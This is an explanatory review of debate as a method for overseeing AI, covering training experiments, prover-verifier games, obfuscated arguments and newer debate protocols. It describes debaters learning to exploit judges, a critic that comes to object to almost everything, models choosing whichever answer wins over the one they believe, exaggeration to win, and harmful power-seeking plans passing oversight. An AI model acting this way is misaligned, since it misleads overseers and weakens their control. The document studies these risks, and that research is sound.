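The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on true labels. This estimate comes from four runs with a critic, three without, and only one with true labels. Kenton and colleagues give more weight to what happened after the peak. On tasks with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

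#### What the results suggest about defensible answers

For most of these problems, the true answer seems to have been defensible. In one test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong final answers. Alice's accuracy started much lower than usual but recovered during training to about its usual peak. The researchers suggest that ignoring the instruction and giving the right answer was an easier way to win than defending a wrong one.

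The effect of instructing Bob to be honest did not last either. In some runs, Bob was prompted to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered, and in others to present the strongest case against Alice. Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did so with either prompt, because it received more reward for objecting.

Alice still did 2.6 percentage points better with true labels than with a critic. Some of that gap may come from correct answers that Alice could have learned to find but couldn't get the judge to accept. The experiment can't confirm this, and Kenton and colleagues say they don't know why accuracy levelled off where it did. Alice and Bob also shared one set of weights, so learning one role may have interfered with learning the other.

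Another result suggests that models can learn what convinces a judge more easily than they can learn mathematics. When the team cut the training data to a fifth, Alice trained on true labels did noticeably worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. Rewards from the judge carried over to new problems much better. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. Rewarding persuasion on a few questions could then affect a debater's behaviour on many others.

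### Knowing the verdict and convincing the judge

Bob's reward levelled off early in training, so the team tested whether the model could do better as a critic. They fixed Alice's solutions, which came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained only Bob, this time using the true labels. They rewarded Bob in two ways.

- In the first version, Bob classified each solution as right or wrong and earned a reward for being correct.
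- In the second, Bob wrote to the same fixed judge as before and earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict. Bob therefore had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on problems it had not trained on. When it had to convince the judge, its reward also rose, but slowly. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the model can tell right solutions from wrong ones, and that persuading the judge of the truth is harder.

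They warn that the two rewards aren't directly comparable, so the distance between the curves doesn't measure how much knowledge Bob failed to convey. The curves also come from separate training runs. The Bob trained to convince the judge may never have become as good at classifying, because it was rewarded for a correct view only when the judge agreed. A stronger test would train Bob to classify first and then to convince the judge.

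Kenton and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the slow progress. The judge's verdicts may be too noisy to show which changes to Bob's critiques helped, or the judge may stick to its first impression. Collecting more verdicts on each critique would reduce the noise, but it would not help if the judge sticks to its first impression. The team did not study the transcripts from this test in detail and left the cause for future work.

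The judge's task may have added to the difficulty. The judge ruled on the final answer, which could still be right even if Bob found a real mistake in Alice's reasoning. The judge might then have to solve the problem itself, which is much harder than checking one disputed step. Kenton and colleagues accept that this takes away some of the advantage debate has in theory. A judge that ruled on the reasoning would have an easier task, but it would also reject some correct answers.

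#### The cost of word limits

A critic with a complicated objection needs space to explain it. In the main experiment, Bob could reason privately at any length, but the team limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and rules, a debater will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

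In their post on the experiment, Kenton and colleagues accept that the word limit could make the judge miss subtle flaws, but they didn't measure this effect. Peak accuracy was similar under all three limits, so tripling the allowance brought no visible benefit. But 150 words may still be too few to explain a subtle mistake, and at that length Bob was already more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. The extra words needed to explain a difficult truth also help a debater that is bluffing.

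Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped a weaker one. The team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. A critique alone gave less protection with this judge than with the normal one. Adding Alice's reply raised the weaker judge's accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached with a critique.

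### What a judge takes from a critic

A critic can fail to convey useful knowledge only if it knows something the judge doesn't. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported that critics helped only when they had such knowledge and the judge checked what they said. These critics received no reward for winning and could agree or disagree with the proposed solution.

The judge's performance was measured by macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying right answers and another for identifying wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything scores badly on it. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, they were about equal. The stronger model in every pairing was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage, a common argument for using critics, didn't predict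 where they would help.

Elasky and colleagues also reviewed correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the successful pairings, it had done so in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge, OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20B, did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. When there was a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's view as if it were testimony. Both conditions failed in each of the two unsuccessful pairings, so the study can't show which matters more.

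*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added competition mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 when it saw only the solution, when it also saw the critic's opening statement, and when it read a full debate. The stronger model in each pair is the debater.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | With critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
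| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
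| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy in five of these eight cases. Compared with just showing the judge the solution, a full debate raised the score by about five points or more in only four. In the fifth case, gpt-oss on mathematics, the consultant's extra speeches lowered the judge's score from 0.750 to 0.682, and debate brought it back to about 0.750.

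Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings from May, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. If the opening statement didn't convince the judge, the rebuttals rarely did. Elasky and colleagues add that rebuttals might still be useful in training, but they didn't test this.

#### Trust as a substitute for argument

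A judge might also accept the critic's conclusion without following its argument. In the coding experiments, the judge Qwen3.5-35B had a recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of the drop probably reflects harder questions, because those are the ones a good critic gets wrong. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was likely accepting the critic's view without checking it, even though they had told it to work through the problem itself.

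This is hard to reconcile with their earlier review, which found that the same judge had checked the solution in nearly all of its correct verdicts when a critic was present. Both could be true if the judge checks only superficially and then reaches the conclusion the critic suggested.

This kind of trust could pass on knowledge that no argument can. A judge that has learned that a critic is usually right could accept the critic's view on a question the judge can't follow, as patients do with doctors. This depends on the critic stating its real opinion. The critics in these experiments had no reason to misstate their opinions, but Bob still came to object to almost everything. A judge that simply trusted such a critic would reject both right and wrong solutions.

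### The price of answers that can be checked

Defending an answer may take more ability than knowing it. Irving and colleagues recognised that debate might therefore produce weaker systems than other kinds of training, which would make developers less likely to use it. They replied that thinking of objections to one's own view is a good way to reason, and that people might not want answers nobody can explain, since such answers may be less trustworthy.

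Later experiments measured how much performance models lose when they must produce answers that a weaker party can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first, using grade-school mathematics (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions written by a larger model, the prover, were correct. The prover had two roles. It was rewarded for convincing correct solutions in the first and for convincing wrong solutions in the second. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people found it easier to check solutions from the first role in a limited time.

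Training the prover only for correct answers produced the highest accuracy, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. Training it to be checkable as well still improved on the starting model's accuracy, but by less than training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 20 percentage points, from 80% to 60%.

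#### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver is trained to get the right answer and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a verifier can check, and is penalized if it changes the answer. They tested this with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The solver got 57.0% of grade-school problems right, and the solver and translator together got 56.9%. A model trained with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' got 22.3%.

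Legibility may not explain all of the much larger gap here. The model trained by the older method had no room to reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee say this could have been another main cause of its low score. The translated solutions did become shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, so they can't show that the solutions were easier to check.

The solver chooses an answer before anyone has to be convinced, so this division of labour removes the incentive to switch to an answer that is easier to defend. But Kim and Lee use an answer key to train the solver and the verifier, and to discourage the translator from making wrong answers convincing. A debate has no answer key, and if the judge's verdict decided the solver's reward instead, the incentive to choose a defensible answer would return.

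A simpler way of making solutions easier to check also failed in the Google DeepMind experiment. Kenton and colleagues asked Alice, without a critic, to write short numbered steps. Alice's accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. They speculate that following the format left Alice less capacity for the mathematics.

#### Explanations that pass every check

In the most recent measurement, *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, November 2026) tested a much more capable model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on the 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In one condition, the model gave only the resulting grid. In the others, it had to write a program that carried out the rule,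 which a computer could check strictly by running it on the worked examples.

The model solved 93 puzzles when it gave the grids directly, and 68 with the best method that required a program. The comparison somewhat favours the direct method, which used more calls to the model. Seven puzzles were solvable only with a program, and the program methods could also stop once a program fitted the examples, saving up to half of their allowed calls.

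Little of the loss came from failing to find a program that fitted the examples. The direct method solved 28 puzzles that none of these program methods solved. For 27 of these, at least one program method had produced a program that reproduced every worked example but gave the wrong grid for the new case. Across all 120 puzzles, the model found a program that fitted the examples for 106, but the program it submitted was wrong for at least 38 of those.

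Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' result shows how a debater could lose with a true answer, although they didn't run debates. Suppose one debater gives the correct grid without a program, and its opponent gives a wrong grid with a program that fits every example. A judge who can only run programs on the examples will find support only for the wrong answer. The first debater would need its own program that fits the examples, and the judge would then have to choose between two programs that both pass the check.

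## True answers whose arguments the judge cannot tell from flawed ones

When debaters make long verbal arguments, the judge may be unable to tell a sound argument for a true answer from an unsound argument for a false one, because every step the judge inspects in either looks fine. Similarly, two programs can fit every worked example of a grid puzzle even though only one gives the right grid for the new case.

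Barnes and Christiano call a long argument obfuscated if it contains a flaw that neither debater can locate. Even if both debaters are certain that its conclusion is false, the honest one can't tell the judge which step to look at. The most it can truthfully say is that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

### The RSA-2048 example

The company RSA published RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, as a factoring challenge. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate over whether this number has any prime factors other than itself.

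The honest debater runs a primality test, a quick calculation that can show a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The test result is that RSA-2048 has factors. The debater supports this with a two-part proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never gives this result for a prime.

The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims must be false. The honest debater can't reliably tell which, because if it could, it could do the same with smaller and smaller ranges until it found a factor, and it can't factor a number this large. It can only reply that one of the two claims must be wrong because its own argument is right.

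The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the primality proof must be wrong, though it doesn't know which, because its own argument is right. Breaking the arguments into smaller steps doesn't help, because in both cases the debate ends at a small claim that one side asserts and the other calls probably true. The claim is always true if it comes from the honest argument, and if it comes from the dishonest one, it is true except in the rare case that the debate lands on a factor.

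Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might convince the judge that checking a proof about primality tests is much easier than factoring. If nobody can find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor means very little. One reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof.

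They found the problem harder to dismiss in their physics debates. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, including puzzles about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They knew of no feature that distinguished these arguments from honest ones, which were also long and depended on many steps. An honest debater could try to debate the suspicious argument's structure. But its suspicion might come from a feeling, acquired by solving many physics problems, that one approach is clean and another is messy, and a layperson can't check that.

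This evidence comes from a small group of people and covers one subject. Barnes and Christiano's team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic was less obviously useful in free-form debates, because dishonest debaters could already rely on ambiguity and evasion.

### How small doubts add up

An opponent can defeat a long honest argument without calling any step false, because small doubts about the steps compound. The table shows a judge's confidence in a conclusion that depends on every step, assuming the doubts are independent.

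| Confidence in each step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 96% | 66% | 29% | 9% |

A judge who is 96% sure of each of 30 steps should think the conclusion is probably unproven. To create this doubt, the opponent only has to call each step "96% likely", which sounds reasonable. In the honest physics arguments, the debaters never disagreed by more than 4 percentage points about any of the smallest claims.

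The judge's confidence falls less than the table shows if the doubts about different steps are related. For example, if the judge's only doubt is whether a textbook cited at every step is reliable, the judge stays 96% sure however many steps there are.

Checking a few steps at random doesn't restore much confidence. Suppose a judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to have no wrong steps or exactly one. The judge checks ten steps and finds no mistake. A flawed argument would pass this check 99% of the time, so the probability that the argument is flawed only falls from 50% to 49.7%. But if the conclusion could be false only when at least a quarter of the steps were wrong, an argument for a false conclusion would pass the same check at most about 6% of the time.

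Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. The argument must be either small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

They also state the conclusion in terms of complexity classes. The original theorem lets debate reach the very large class PSPACE, but only if the debaters have unlimited computing power. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano say, people can trust only conclusions in MA. This class, named after Merlin and Arthur, contains the problems where one party can write out a proof of manageable length for a checker who may make random choices. For every true claim, there must be a proof that the checker accepts more than two thirds of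 the time. For a false claim, the checker must accept any supposed proof less than one third of the time. The debaters would therefore have to write out the whole argument, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept that the argument must be written out in full and ask how little of it a person has to read. Their simplest protocol has three steps.

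1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Where a step depends on human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, putting at most one question to a person. If the step is right, Alice's answer stands. Otherwise Bob wins.

Obfuscation fails here because every step is already written out in a form that Bob can check. In the RSA debate, the dishonest debater would have to write out a check of every candidate factor, which would take far too long, while the honest debater would only have to write out the proof about the primality test.

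A second version allows for people who disagree. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and Alice reviews the published studies. She leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

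Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if patient readers could verify an answer from a full written argument, the debater on the right side can win with only slightly more computation than the argument itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When people's verdicts vary, the theorem also requires that small errors in predicting them can't add up to a large change in the result. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would collect about 20 million verdicts on the disputed step even in a favourable case. The theorem therefore describes how the required resources grow and doesn't show that the protocol is practical.

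The main drawback is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI may have learned shortcuts that let it solve a problem in far fewer steps than a human-readable argument would need. If the length of the human-readable version is the cube of the length of the AI's version, 1,000 steps become a billion. A true answer reached this way is indefensible under the protocol, because Alice can't write out the supporting argument. She should still give the answer, state how confident she is, and say that she has no complete argument a person could check. Bob can then win by pointing to the gap, but the user learns what Alice believes and why the debate can't confirm it.

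Alice could try to save space by writing the short version and expanding only the step that Bob disputes. But this brings back the problem of obfuscation, because Bob has to choose a step before he sees the details, and he may know that one of the steps is wrong without knowing which.

The same post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve problems like the ones her argument depends on. In the RSA case, Bob could multiply two primes he chose himself, so that he knows the factors, and ask Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If Alice couldn't work it out, the judge would have little reason to believe her claims about RSA-2048. The post reports that the idea works in some cases and fails in others.

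### Prover-estimator debate

In the recursive debates that fail when arguments are obfuscated, Bob has to find the false step in Alice's argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shifts the burden to Alice. Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of her argument is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
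2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is off, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. The debate continues with that subclaim. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last one.

Each round is scored by comparing Bob's earlier estimate for the claim with the figure implied by his estimates for its subclaims. Alice gains if the two differ in the direction she predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, Bob's estimate is compared with the human verdict instead. The stakes grow each round, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob recovers her earlier losses.

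Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 has no factor. She divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains one. Exactly one range contains the smaller prime factor, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that each range has a 10% chance of containing it. Alice will probably pick a range without a factor, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points, and if she divides that range into ten again, he'll be off by about one point. Bob's estimate is far off only for the range that contains the factor, and Alice can't exploit that error because she doesn't know which range it is.

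The paper proves that if Alice gives the true answer, knows the answer to every subclaim that might come up, and has a stable argument, she can secure a certain minimum average payoff whatever Bob does. It also proves that if she often answers falsely, Bob can keep her average payoff clearly below that minimum using a limited multiple of her computing effort. This second guarantee doesn't require stability.

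#### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is ρ-stable if errors in the answers to its subclaims change the main answer with probability at most ρε whenever no single subclaim is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. This must hold for every ε and every pattern of errors within that limit. When ρ is small, a low error rate in the subclaims is unlikely to change the main answer.

The paper gives the example of a claim that most published studies find a drug effective. The table uses 99 studies and compares a clear majority, a bare majority, and a chain of 30 necessary steps.

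| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Highest chance of a wrong conclusion if each part is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the claim | 17 | 3.9 | 3.9% |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| All 30 steps must be true | 1 | 30 | 30% |

With 66 supporting studies, an average of 0.66 are wrong at any time. Changing the majority takes 17 simultaneous errors, which can happen at most 0.66/17, or 3.9%, of the time. With 50 supporting studies, one error is enough, so if the errors never coincide, they change the majority 50% of the time.

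A July 2026 revision corrected a mistake in the main theorem. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the others. The corrected definition uses only how often each subclaim is wrong on its own. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) had reported that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence. The correction affects honest arguments because independence no longer counts toward stability, since the new definition allows errors to coincide in the most damaging way.

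Suppose a conclusion depends on 30 steps, each supported by a majority of three sources, and each source is wrong 1% of the time. If the sources err independently, the conclusion fails less than 1% of the time. If errors always occur in pairs, with two sources wrong about the same step, and no two steps fail at once, it fails 45% of the time. The protocol has to allow for the second case even when the debaters know the errors are independent.

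#### What stability costs

An honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds after the opening one and the stake in the final round is 1. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/256. Training therefore has to detect a small difference between honest and dishonest play, which shrinks as arguments get deeper or less stable. Bob's task also grows quickly with the number of subclaims per round, because he must consider every combination of answers. The proof's limit on his computation includes a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice couldn't put 99 studies into a single round.

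The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but constructing it requires the correct answers. The proof doesn't show that training would find the strategy. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Irving added that Bob must know roughly what Alice knows. If she is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer an argument in ways he can't defend against.

Beth Barnes, who had led the physics debates, praised the theory there but didn't think it solved her original examples. A judge can always avoid false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but her problem was how to accept the honest arguments that look the same. She did think her honest debaters might have won more often if they had relied on several independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed that the question needs experiments, and said most studies since the original paper had been too weak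 to detect the problem.

A true answer remains indefensible when Alice knows only an unstable argument for it, such as a long chain of necessary steps. She may get almost no reward for giving that answer. A false answer would get almost none either, so she has no incentive to lie but little incentive to be honest. Alice should say what she believes and add that her argument fails if any part of it does. If Bob suspects a flaw but can't find it, he should report his actual probabilities rather than claim to have found it.

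### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem, in which Bob no longer states probabilities. He either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a part of it to check.

1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each. If these answers don't lead to her claim under a rule agreed in advance, she loses.
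2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. This figure is the same ρ as before. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues with it.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the verdict.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and the limit is 4. If most of the papers don't support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which papers she has misreported, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of catching an error is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%.

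Li and colleagues prove that an honest Alice always wins if she can answer every subclaim and keep her argument under the limit. If Alice's main answer is false, she loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d. This holds on every question, whereas prover-estimator debate gives guarantees only on average. Bob also has one good strategy against every possible Alice, which should make training easier.

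Exposing a false answer can take many debates. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, a false answer may be caught only once in 1,024 debates, so Bob needs about 3,000 debates for a 95% chance of exposing it. This is far fewer than the 9.5 billion final subclaims in a full argument with 99 branches at every level. But if training rewarded Alice after each debate separately, a false answer might win 99.9% of the time, almost as often as a true one.

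Breaking a fragile argument into smaller pieces doesn't avoid the limit. A chain of 32 necessary steps can be split into halves, then quarters, and so on for five rounds. Each round has a ρ of only 2, but the chance of catching a single flaw is 1/2⁵, or one in 32, the same as picking a step at random.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better than theirs if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can ask people for verdicts but can't use any knowledge of how they reach them. With any such protocol, Bob and the judge together need a number of verdicts that grows at least in proportion to ρ^d. Their protocol is called instance-optimal because this limit applies to each particular argument, not just the hardest ones. The researchers suggest that a better protocol might draw on what Bob knows about the subject, since theirs only requires him to understand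 how the argument fits together.

Methods that don't use debate can also need robust arguments. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give protocols in which a single AI proves its answer to a checker without an opponent. Some of these protocols work only if the answer would stay the same when a small fraction of the human judgements behind it changed. The paper cites an earlier proof that no such method can work efficiently for every computation, because the checker might have to verify every judgement in a fragile computation. People may therefore not need a second debater for some robust arguments.

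#### The close vote

Under Li and colleagues' protocol, a true claim loses automatically if the only argument for it is too sensitive. This rules out most long proofs, even if both debaters understand them perfectly and Bob could spot any mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could get around this by writing mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and debating only the rest.

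Claims about close votes have no such remedy. Suppose that exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim, which is a majority. If Alice reports the count correctly, she loses, because a single error would overturn the majority.

She does better by exaggerating. With the limit at 4, she has to say that at least 66 papers support the claim. Sixteen of these reports would be false, and Bob would pick one of them 24% of the time. In a single debate with one round, she would therefore win 76% of the time by exaggerating and never by giving the honest count. Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it protects users against a false main answer, and hers is true. Repeating the debate makes the exaggeration less likely to survive, but exaggerating still can't do worse than giving the honest count.

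If the rules let Alice choose a different claim, she could make one that is both true and stable. With the same limit, the narrowest range centred on 50 that she could defend is "between 26 and 74 papers support it". This hedge is honest if she also gives the exact count, but if she gives only the range, she withholds nearly everything she knows.

She should say that 50 papers support the claim, that this is a majority, and that one mistake would reverse it. This is a reasonable move in the game only if a debate can end without a winner. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a rule that allows this when neither side makes a complete and convincing case. The rule is meant to spare the judge from ruling on obfuscated arguments.

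Whether Alice would then report the true count depends on how much an undecided debate is worth and how many papers Bob can check. Suppose an undecided debate is worth half a win, and Alice must survive every check to win. Exaggerating is the better choice if Bob checks one or two papers, since it succeeds 76% of the time with one check and 57% with two. With three checks it succeeds only 43% of the time, so she does better to report the true count.

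## Whether a debater that gives defensible answers is honest and safe

If 50 of 99 papers support a claim and Alice lies to win the debate by reporting 66, a user who asked only whether most of the papers support the claim still gets a correct answer. Judging such a debater requires separate words for saying what is true and saying what one believes.

### Honesty, truthfulness and lies

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system honest if it asserts only what it believes, truthful if it states almost nothing false, and undeluded if almost everything it believes is true. A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore also truthful.

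These definitions restrict only what a system says, so a system that never speaks counts as honest and truthful. Debate requires more, because a debater has to answer the question. Evans and colleagues describe a fuller ideal, broad truthfulness, in which a system also avoids misleading people with true statements, gives useful information and is open about the limits of its knowledge. A debater that knows the count is 50 and says only "between 26 and 74" is truthful in the narrow sense but not the broad one.

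Evans and colleagues recommend holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness instead of honesty, because an evaluator can check a statement against the world but has no reliable way to find out what a system believes. They add that a fully truthful system is almost certain to be honest. However, this holds only if the system is truthful on every subject, and a debater trained on a judge's verdicts may be truthful only on subjects where true answers win debates.

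Suppose two debaters know the true answers to 100 questions. On 90 of them, the true answer usually beats every rival. On the other ten, some false answer beats it 60% of the time. One debater always gives the answer it believes, while the other works out which answer is defensible and gives that. They give the same answers to the 90 questions, so a test that uses only those questions can't distinguish them. If they debate each other on all 100, the first debater wins 49% of the time. This small disadvantage comes entirely from the ten questions on which they differ, so training would steadily discourage honesty on those ten.

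An experimenter who tests honesty with an answer key will probably draw most questions from the 90, because people tend to have answer keys for questions that someone has already settled with a convincing argument.

The second debater is truthful on 90 questions without having any disposition to be honest. *Truthful AI* captures this difference by defining a lie, without mentioning belief, as a false statement that a system selects for its own benefit, with little or no selection for truth. One test is whether the statement would have changed if the facts had been different. The first debater's answers would change with the facts, but on the ten questions the second debater's answers would change only if the judge's likely verdict changed.

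### Reporting knowledge or predicting the verdict

Paul Christiano argued in 2020 that training could easily produce something like the second debater. He calls information accessible if the trainer can check it, or if the simplest model that gives the checkable answers would also provide it. He calls any other information in the model inaccessible. For example, a model might predict what a person will say next by building a detailed picture of that person's thoughts. The trainer can check only the predictions, and the model would need extra machinery to put the picture into words.

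Suppose the trainer asks whether the person is happy. The model could learn to translate its picture into words, or it could learn to work out which answer will most please the trainer. Christiano calls the second the instrumental policy.

Both policies give true answers to questions that the trainer can check, because the true answers to those questions also please the trainer. On other questions, a capable model following the instrumental policy scores at least as well as it would under the other policy, since it picks whatever answer scores best. It scores higher whenever the truth looks slightly wrong to the trainer. Even if the trainer's checks are perfect, the two policies only tie, so the reward doesn't determine which one the model learns.

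In a debate, a debater following the instrumental policy works out which answer will win and gives that answer. Having an opponent makes true answers win more often, which moves questions from the group of ten into the group of 90. But it gives a debater no reason to report its beliefs on the questions left in the group of ten.

Christiano also suspects that the instrumental policy may be simpler to learn. A model that already predicts people well can apply that skill to its trainer, whereas honest reporting requires it to also learn to translate its internal knowledge into answers. However, the instrumental policy takes more computation, because the model has to work out what is true and then choose what to say. Training could favour policies that use less computation, but Christiano expects that selecting for low computation instead of simplicity would make models less capable. He describes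 the argument as informal and thinks there is a reasonable chance that one of its gaps leads to a solution.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), which studies persuasion rather than debate, reports that language models behaved much worse after training that rewarded them only for changing people's beliefs. The models also made things up, sometimes through deception and sometimes through hallucination, so an invented fact doesn't prove that a model knew it was false. In that setting, clearer guidance on strategy, a stronger starting model and a reward that took conduct into account made the models both better behaved and more persuasive.

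Christiano concluded that neither debate nor amplification is likely to be enough by itself. In amplification, a related method, a person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants that each handle a part. He expects that models will eventually have knowledge that neither method brings out. He didn't count this against debate in particular, since he knew of no approach that made real progress on the problem.

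In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes said that she and Christiano mostly didn't expect developers to train AI systems by debate. They studied it because people can easily act out a debate, and because its limits are basically the same as those of amplification. She said Geoffrey Irving was more inclined to think that developers would use something like debate.

### Why defensible answers might be enough

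A debater that leaves out what it can't defend might still be safe, and Irving and colleagues doubted that people would want answers nobody can explain. They argued that if debate takes longer to produce equally strong systems, people could wait and still get most of the benefit, as long as the delay is acceptable. They also considered honest ignorance fine but thought successful lies could be disastrous. By that standard, a method that answers fewer questions is acceptable if debaters admit ignorance on the rest. The judge can encourage this by rewarding justified admissions.

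Barnes told Filan that if overseers could learn everything a model knows, they could ask whether it was deceiving them. She thought that learning everything would be sufficient for safety, but was less sure that it was necessary. An overseer can do without a model's unexplained hunch about which material would make a better battery, but needs to know whether a plan would give the model control of the company's servers.

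The dangerous facts may also be easier to argue for. In Barnes's example, one copy of a model proposes a plan, and another says the plan would give the model a lot of power. The trainer penalises the plan if the second copy can support this claim, and approves it if the second copy can't and the plan otherwise looks good.

This approval is the weak point, because the trainer treats the lack of a convincing objection as evidence that the plan is safe. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 plans, ten of them harmful, and a critic can convince the judge about eight of the ten. If the overseer runs every plan that survives criticism, two harmful plans will run. The overseer could instead run only the plans that a debater can show to be safe. A harmful plan would then run only if a debater could win with a false claim about its safety, but the overseer would also reject every safe plan that nobody could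 defend, perhaps hundreds of them. The protection that debate offers therefore depends partly on what the overseer does when a debate doesn't settle whether a plan is safe.

Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that could recognise wrong mathematics solutions but struggled to convince the judge that they were wrong. This suggests that a critic could also recognise some harmful plans without being able to convince the judge. But a mathematics solution is wrong if it contains a single slip, while a plan to seize power probably needs several visible steps, and a critic could point to any of them.

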